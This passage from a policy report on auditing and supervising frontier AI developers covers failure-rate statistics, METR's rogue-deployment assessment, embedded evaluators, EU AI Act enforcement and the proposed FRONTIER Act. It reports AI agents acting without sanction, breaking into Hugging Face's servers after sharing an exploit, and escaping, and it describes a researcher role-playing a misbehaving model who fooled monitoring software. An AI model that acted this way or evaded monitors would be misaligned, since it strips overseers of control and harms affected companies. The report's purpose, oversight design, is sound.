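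Suppose another tester had made only 10 runs. If each run has an 8.2% chance of going wrong, and so a 91.8% chance of going well, the tester would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.918^10). With 30 runs, that chance would still be about 8%.

The calculation also works in reverse, to show how high the true failure rate p could plausibly be after n runs with no failures. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with about 1%. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to get the bound down to one in 10,000. That matters because developers use agents on this scale.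 OpenAI started tens of thousands in the July experiments alone.

The rule assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, that the runs don't influence one another, that the test resembles real use and that the tester notices every failure. AISI's data don't fit the first assumption. The runs involved seven models, and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one, Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5 accounted for a seventh of the runs and nine of the ten runs that failed. Its failure rate would be above 50% and the combined rate for the other six about 1%, so the average of 8.2% would describe none of the models well.

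About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, many of them after a single agent had found a way into the company's servers and posted it on the agents' message board. Because the runs influenced one another, they can't be counted as 700 independent failures, and for the same reason, good behavior by 1,200 agents that share a message board can't be counted as 1,200 independent passes.

### Assurance levels

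Examinations differ so much in depth that readers need to know how far they can rely on each one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its computers, security and decision-making. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect the conclusions.

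Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at level 1 and recommended level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. By this account, no auditor can currently promise to catch a frontier developer determined to deceive. A law that required only "an independent audit" might produce nothing better than level 1, so the wording of audit duties matters. It also matters who licenses and pays the auditors, which a later section covers.

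Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, if an auditor found that monitoring software covered all of a company's internal agents, the finding might lapse once the company connected those agents to a new system. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, and use automated checks for software that changes every day. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but findings that lapse would limit what those organisations could claim.

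### METR's pilot at four developers

METR had already tried examining whole companies before the July incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

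METR asked whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity. For means, it combined test results with information about the engineering work agents were doing at the companies. For motive, it looked at incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, and at habits that training might have rewarded. For opportunity, it studied the companies' monitoring.

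METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the plan almost at once if it had also been reading the researcher's notes. Advanced models at the time needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning, so METR judged that it would have been very hard for those models to do the same.

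METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion is a poor guide to the models in use by December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they had other protections. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't know whether another company started and dropped out. Participants could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR avoided inviting comparisons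 between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. The pilot therefore gives a useful picture of the four companies together, but it wouldn't help a regulator much in deciding which of them needed attention first.

### Embedded evaluators

Most outside testing used to be done on a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The alternative is to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow training and internal use as they happen.

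In September 2026 Amodei promised to do this at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first firm Anthropic named for the work was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and already ran a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

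On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of the company's research showed that deep access doesn't guarantee an informative public report.

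OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. But the accord asks only for independent external auditors or evaluators, a much weaker commitment than Altman's.

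Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Without such a focus, an evaluator can spend months there without settling any particular question. If a company claims that its monitoring covers every internal agent, for example, an evaluator can look for one that it misses. Testing specific claims gives the work a definite end and makes the result easier to report. But it also leaves the developer to choose the claims, so someone else needs to be able to add claims that the developer would rather not make.

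### Trade secrets and the risks of access

Developers have to protect security information as well as trade secrets, since a full description of their safeguards could help an attacker get around them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies also worry that embedded evaluators could carry information to rivals. The measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two developers seems reasonable, but having employees observe would make it harder for staff to speak frankly.

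Evaluators often need evidence that companies want to keep secret. To judge how dangerous a model is, they may need to know how the company trained it and how much computing power it used. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reports that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

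Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek to approve the full text but does redact confidential information. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to obtain written approval before publishing, and defined confidential information to include the testers' own work product.

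Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise. Some auditors could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The board, senior managers and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. This protects trade secrets fairly well, but the public still has to trust the people who read the full report. If a regulator is among them, at least one reader doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The next section considers what legal powers the regulator would need.

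Inspectors also have to keep their tests confidential from the developer. A developer that learns the test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the results would then mean little. OpenAI offers some testers an arrangement under which it keeps none of the data they send to its models. An inspector with tests to protect would want the same arrangement.

Access also creates security risks. Every extra person or computer with access to a model's weights gives a thief another target. Apollo suggests protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work, which would have to exist before the examiners arrived. Examiners can also do damage themselves. In July, AISI, a government tester, used the open internet and reduced safeguards to find out what models could do. During the tests, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept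 its code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. An inspectorate that tested models in the same way would need to contain them at least as well as it expects developers to.

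## Government inspectors and continuous supervision

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI's invitation, and their work there lasted six days. Under supervision, a public regulator would examine a developer year after year, raise concerns and check what the company did about them. The company couldn't send the examiners away. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills describes supervision as combining officials' power to obtain non-public information without opening a formal investigation with the power to use their own judgment about what to do with it.

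### Fixed rules, one-off approval and supervision

Under a fixed rule, every company knows in advance what it must do, such as running a particular test before releasing a model, and officials can easily check compliance. But a test can stop measuring the danger long before a legislature or agency changes the rule.

With one-off approval, a regulator examines a product and decides whether the company may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. This suits products that stay the same afterwards, but a developer can change an AI model the day after approval.

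Suppose instead that a supervisor learns from a developer's quarterly report that agents inside the company can now use its training computers. The supervisor asks for the logs, interviews some engineers and finds that the agents have more permissions than they need. It tells the company to remove the extra ones and checks a month later that it has. Nobody had to write a rule about this arrangement beforehand. In Wills's proposal, the law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a set size, unless they submitted to supervision. If a company refused to make a change, the supervisor could then delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

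Wills accepts that this much discretion has drawbacks. Companies may not know how to comply, officials may make arbitrary decisions, and supervisors may become too deferential or too strict. The supervisors' files would also attract hackers. People who fear the state more than the companies will worry most about arbitrary decisions.

The law also has to define who is supervised, and many AI laws and bills start from the model and its training computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the law should select companies instead. Its example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The model almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Such models improve when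 they use more computation on each answer, which a threshold for training computation doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk comes from the company rather than from any single model. What a manufacturer does after shipping a drug rarely makes that drug more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its monitoring, and no test of a model would reveal either. The July break-in supports their view, since weak controls at the company contributed to it. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap way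 to train a dangerous model.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation combined the two approaches in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would check whether each company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private assessors might later help check compliance, but the government itself would always judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

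ARI proposes a system modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, with one team to test models and another to examine company practices. Each team could find problems the other would miss. Testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had not responded, while examiners could find that the company never ran a test it had promised. Developers would also report how much of their research was done by AI, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. These reports would help with models that change between yearly audits, although someone would still have to define "material".

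The blueprint is a policy outline that Congress would still have to turn into a bill. Its fixed standards would limit the supervisor's discretion, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The regulator could tighten the standards but never reduce the safety margin they provide. This rule would stop companies from weakening their promises under competitive pressure, but it would also make a badly chosen standard hard to undo.

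### The European Union's powers, in order

The European Union already has some of these powers. Its executive, the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. The duties began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

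The usual starting point is a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission to ask for the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, or for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, extend this to the model's weights, the computers that host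 it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. To keep the evaluators' test questions secret, the Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they were doing.

On paper, this is close to the equal access that Apollo Research wants for outside testers. But the powers mainly cover documents and models. Articles 91 to 93 contain no express right to enter a developer's offices or question its staff, both of which bank examiners do routinely. Evaluators with full access to a model might therefore never learn that employees had ignored a warning about it.

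The Commission may then use *Article 93* to ask a company to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls these requests, a company that ignores one can be liable for a fine. The power to demand compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which cover duties such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most powerful models. The Commission seems able to order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A company can avoid further action by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

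In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, once it has initial evidence of an infringement. But keeping a model off the market, like the ban in the US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would do little about a model the company uses only internally.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, including its safety duties, and for refusing information, access or a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.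 The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and investigative steps restart that period. These safeguards are reasonable, but the company may have replaced the model several times before the Commission imposes a fine.

### What the Commission has done since August

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He describes the earlier approach as "very cooperative". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One set asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required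 summaries of their training data.

After the summer's break-ins, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

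In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Publicly, the Commission had therefore used only the first power in the chain. Four months is not long for an investigation of this kind, so its restraint is little indication of whether it will use the others.

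The case may depend on whether the Act covers a model still being tested. Some lawyers say the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that interpretation, the Commission could punish a break-in but would have trouble inspecting the unsafe test that led to it. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader theory, that the incidents could show the companies had failed to assess risk during internal research.

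The Commission is also still building its capacity to check what companies tell it. In July it announced a new enforcement team of 38 people, according to the headline of McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. It has a panel of 60 outside experts and in September was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers say they want the Commission to be ready to use every power in the chain. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computation they used, and want the EU to be able to verify those reports.

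### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

The main government testers of AI models in the United States and Britain rely on agreements with developers, and neither has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and Britain's AISI is part of the government's technology department. Both test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and advise developers and their own governments.

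The agreements have produced useful work, but companies can delay or refuse testing. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not yet let the UK institute test models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit five months earlier. Access improved later. A developer that publishes its models' weights can't refuse testing. CAISI, for example, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing its permission.

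One advantage of voluntary testing is that companies may speak more freely to an agency that can't fine them. ARI's blueprint keeps some of this advantage by using CAISI as a technical adviser and leaving binding decisions to a regulator. For now, AISI has experienced testers but can't require companies to give it access, while the Commission can require access but is still building the facilities to make use of it.

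### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and aircraft certification

Governments have tried several ways of placing examiners close to companies in older industries. The table shows the American arrangements for three of these industries.

| Industry | Where the examiners work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Public employees work in dedicated teams, partly at the bank | The Comptroller of the Currency charges banks fees; the Federal Reserve uses its own income and bills the largest banks |
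| Nuclear power | Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have offices at each plant | Mostly the plant owners, through fees |
| Aircraft design | Selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The manufacturer pays these employees; public money pays FAA staff |

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still open, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review that April found that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. The examiners already had access to the bank, so more access alone wouldn't have solved this. Supervisors also need deadlines after which unanswered warnings lead to penalties.

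The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nearly missed a serious accident risk at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage developed. In late 2001, NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of December so the lid could be inspected, but they let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced this decision. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure if it had to decide whether to interrupt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

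In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated checks to employees of the company being checked. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA and that the FAA had supervised its delegates poorly. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by giving the FAA more say over who could act for it. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it could never hire, which also makes it tempting in AI, but the delegates' careers depend on the company whose work they judge.

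These cases are all failures of supervision, and the accidents that examiners prevented don't make the news. To find out whether inspections usually help, researchers have to compare similar workplaces with and without them.

### Two field studies of inspections

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspection sites at random within high-hazard industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no measurable loss of jobs, sales or business survival. Because the sites were chosen at random, the difference in injuries probably results from the inspections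 rather than from some prior difference between the firms.

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a much weaker result. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the rest. Before the experiment, the regulator had concentrated its visits on the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, and the random visits found few of those. They estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

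The two results are compatible, because the California study compared some inspection with little or none, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to a system that was already targeting the worst offenders. The Gujarat estimate also supports Wills's case for discretion, provided that officials have some information to guide it. An inspectorate could examine every frontier developer, since there are so few, but it would have to choose which systems, dates and claims to look at within each one. Incident reports and complaints from staff could guide most of these choices. Some random checks would also be worthwhile, since a company can't prepare for them and inspectors may find problems that nobody has reported.

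Neither study shows how large the effect would be in AI. Injuries and factory emissions are common enough to count, so researchers could measure whether inspections reduced them. Dangerous failures at AI developers may be rare or go unnoticed, and there are too few frontier developers to run a trial on 400 of them.

### When a penalty deters

Part of an inspection's effect comes from the threat of a penalty. In a simple economic model, a company decides whether to break a rule by comparing the gain with the penalty it expects. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

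inspection probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation.

Here the detection probability is the chance that an inspection, if it happens, finds the violation. In an invented example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion faces a fine of 3%, or $600 million. Skipping a required safety measure would gain the company $150 million, and an inspection would detect half of such violations. The expected fine is then the inspection probability × 0.5 × $600 million. This equals the $150 million gain when the inspection probability is 50%, so inspections have to be slightly more likely than that for the company to expect a loss from cheating.

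If the inspectors detected only a fifth of violations, the expected fine would be $120 million even if they came every time, and the company would still gain by cheating. Better inspectors would help, but more frequent visits might not, because inspectors with the same blind spot would keep missing the same violation. This matters for AI because, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors can't yet promise to catch a developer determined to deceive them.

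The model leaves out a lot. The 3% is a maximum, and if the Commission imposed a tenth of it, $60 million, the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The gain could also be much larger than $150 million if the violation let the company release an AI model months before its rivals. A fine that arrives five years later deters less than an immediate one. But losing access to the European market or the trust of customers might cost the company far more than the fine.

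The model also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. Virkkunen says developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a company can't calculate the gain from a violation it hasn't noticed. A fine for negligence may still encourage companies to look harder for violations, and an inspector may find one before the company does. The condition also leaves out harm to other people, even though a violation worth $150 million to a company could cause billions in damage.

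### Paying inspectors and keeping them independent

Inspectors who detect only a fifth of violations may simply lack the skills or the time. Wills expects governments to struggle to match the industry's salaries, though he thinks some experts would accept less for the chance to serve the public and make real decisions. ARI suggests placing examiners in an organisation with special hiring and pay rules, such as a national laboratory. The cost would be small by the industry's standards. If 100 examiners cost $1 million each per year, including support, the total would be $100 million, and ARI's blueprint would cover only developers that spend at least that much on training in a year. Paying examiners more than other officials would be politically awkward, but governments could afford it.

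Fees on developers could cover the cost, as they do for nuclear plants. If the law sets the fee and the company can't withhold it or choose its examiner, the payment gives the company little influence. An agency funded by only five or six large companies would still need a reserve from another source, so that it could afford to suspend one of them.

Regulatory capture often happens without bribery. Inspectors who work beside a company's employees every day can come to see problems as the company does, and some may hope to work there later. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to examine its supervision of banks. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to disagree with their superiors.

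Rotation is the usual remedy, and the NRC generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. A shorter limit would make more sense in AI, since ChatGPT has existed for less than seven years. ARI would also rotate examination teams and restrict movement between examiners and the developers they examine. But each change of team loses knowledge, and the new examiners have to learn much of it from the company. ARI would have officials review any marked disagreement between two assessments of the same developer, which makes it harder for a single friendly examiner to hide a problem. An inspector general outside the chain of command can make it harder for the agency as a whole to hide one, as at Davis-Besse.

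Strict independence rules can also exclude the people who know most. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't automatically bar METR or Apollo Research, but the Commission would have to weigh their agreements with OpenAI before appointing them. Until governments train more of their own examiners, they will often have to choose between experts with ties to the industry and independent people who have never worked inside a frontier developer.

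## Private auditors under public rules

A government that can't hire enough experienced examiners could license private organisations to do the work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their design, the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators whose methods it expects to achieve them. Every AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The private regulators set the detailed requirements and compete for customers, while officials check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that doesn't achieve the outcomes.

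Legislators have since taken up a weaker version, in which the government licenses private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess frontier developers. An IVO recommends changes but doesn't write binding rules.

### What private examiners could do better

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for any law to keep up. It therefore wants the law to set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. An IVO that discovers a flaw in its test could use a better one the next day, whereas a US agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing a regulation.

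Private bodies can also pay more than the civil service, and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the relevant expertise. An IVO that lacked a biologist could subcontract the biology work to a specialist. The third advantage is variety, because if every inspector used the same official test, they would all miss the same problems at every developer.

Variety helps less if each developer deals with only one IVO, because nobody else would catch what that IVO misses at that developer. Competition could even do harm, since IVOs would compete for business from the companies they examine, and a company might prefer the IVO least likely to find problems. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging IVOs on outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare accident rates. But five years without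 an AI catastrophe would be little evidence that an IVO was any good. Officials would have to judge its methods directly, so the government would still need some experts, though fewer than if it did all the inspections itself.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July as H.R. 9925. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

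Their earlier discussion draft had a single threshold for large developers, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill has three tiers, and each higher tier keeps the duties of the one below and adds more.

| Tier in the July bill | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
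| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months; hire an outside auditor each year |
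| Very large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

The revenue and spending figures are three-year totals that include a developer's affiliates. The "very large" tier therefore starts at an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would almost certainly all qualify.

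A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter a tier. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on AI over three years but takes in only $40 million. It would not count as large, so it would not have to provide a safety framework, an audit or a summary of its internal use. If its revenue rose to $55 million, all those duties would begin, although its models might be no more dangerous. A company that spent $12 billion and took in $4.5 billion would need a yearly audit but not an IVO.

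The sponsors look at spending so that smaller innovators can avoid needless paperwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A spending threshold of $1 billion already protects small firms, so the extra revenue test mostly excludes well-funded developers that don't yet sell much, including any that keep their best models for internal use.

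The bill would let the regulator raise all these thresholds but not lower them. Every two years, the regulator would have to review whether an increase was warranted. It would also have to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risks, taking account of gains in efficiency. These instructions conflict, because greater efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold. If, for example, better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model after four years with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover the new model.

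A one-way power stops an ambitious agency from extending its reach to small companies, which matters to people who fear the state more than they fear the developers. Congress could get much of the same protection by letting the agency make reductions and giving itself a fixed period to reject them.

### From licence to revocation

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out the applicant's tests and methods, how the applicant would keep them up to date, who would do the work, and how the applicant would get companies to correct problems. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first one with spare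 capacity got its licence, so the duty would never begin if no suitable IVO applied.

The auditor who checks a large developer each year would assess whether the company had followed its own safety framework, and wouldn't need a licence. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. If a company promised to run one weak test for hacking ability and ran it, it could pass the audit and still get a bad assessment from the IVO. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, described in the previous section, would let only government examiners judge whether a company's framework and practices were good enough.

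The bill's definition of "good enough" makes this division of labour more questionable. Safety measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An IVO would therefore have to decide, for example, how many medical discoveries would justify a given chance of mass death, and technical expertise can't settle that.

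The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems for its assessment, which would cover internal use as well as released models. The company could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its access. The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it.

Suppose the IVO delivers a report on 1 March. The Under Secretary and the company receive it at the same time, so the company can't soften it before officials see it. By 15 March, the company has to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By 31 March, the company must send the Under Secretary that opinion with its own summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The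 Under Secretary can read the full version and review any redaction that looks too broad.

If the IVO later learned that one of its favourable findings no longer held, it would have to file a new report within seven days. This is close to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should lapse when conditions change, but it depends on the IVO noticing the change. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

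The bill's main weakness is that its part on IVOs contains no express duty to make the corrections an IVO recommends, although a company that refused access or failed to file a report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Another provision tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", so regulations might add such a duty. Otherwise a company could accept every visit and answer every letter on time without changing anything. If the IVO believed that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order, a power covered in the next section. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before that point.

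An IVO would lose its licence if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing.

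Courts would add little to that pressure. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a frontier model, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with protection this broad, a careless IVO would risk almost nothing except its licence.

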